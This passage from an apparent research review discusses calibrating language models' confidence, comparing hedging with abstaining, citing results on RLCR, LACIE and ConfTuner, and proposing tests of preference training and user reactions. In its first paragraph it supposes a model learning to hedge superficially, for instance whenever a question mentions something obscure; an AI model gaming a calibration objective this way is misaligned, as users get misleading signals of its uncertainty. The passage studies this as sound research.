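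Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that hedging is a better goal than abstaining because models can't separate their right answers from their wrong ones well enough to abstain selectively. They simulated a well-calibrated model that got 25% of answers wrong and had a discrimination of 0.71, close to RLCR's. To cut its errors to 5% by abstaining, it would have had to withhold 52% of its right answers. Hedging lets the user keep those answers, with a warning. They propose matching the confidence of the wording to how consistently the model gives the same answer, which requires no answer key. But a model can be consistently wrong, and it could also learn to hedge superficially, such as whenever a question mentions something obscure.

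### What happens after calibration training

If developers follow calibration training with preference training, a reward model that penalises hedges could undo the gain. Yona and colleagues list preserving a model's ability to gauge its own uncertainty through later training as an open problem. Even a small extra training stage can reduce accuracy. When Damani and colleagues trained their mathematics model on 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis before applying RLCR, calibration improved, but accuracy on new tasks fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

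Preferences can also reward calibration, so preference training doesn't have to damage it. LACIE, a method from 2024, trains a model on preferences that depend on how confident a listener becomes after hearing its answers. In Li and colleagues' tests, LACIE lowered the average calibration error of all three models. For one model, the error fell from 0.44 to 0.37 with LACIE and to 0.19 with ConfTuner. A corrected reward model, like those of Leng and colleagues, might also protect calibration. A direct test would give an RLCR model ordinary preference training and measure its stated confidence and its hedges at intervals, then repeat the process with the calibration reward retained.

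Commercial developers also have to consider whether people want calibrated answers. Yona and colleagues discuss the objection that users prefer decisive answers and find constant hedging tiresome. They reply that a model need only flag the particular date or line of code it doubts, and needn't hedge in creative work at all. That is plausible, but they didn't test it on users. Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment is more encouraging, since customers preferred the more honest chatbot once they knew how their purchases had turned out. But that chatbot learned from hindsight ratings and stated no probabilities. To test calibrated answers directly, researchers could show people the same answers with and without RLCR's confidence put into words, and collect ratings before and after revealing which answers were right.
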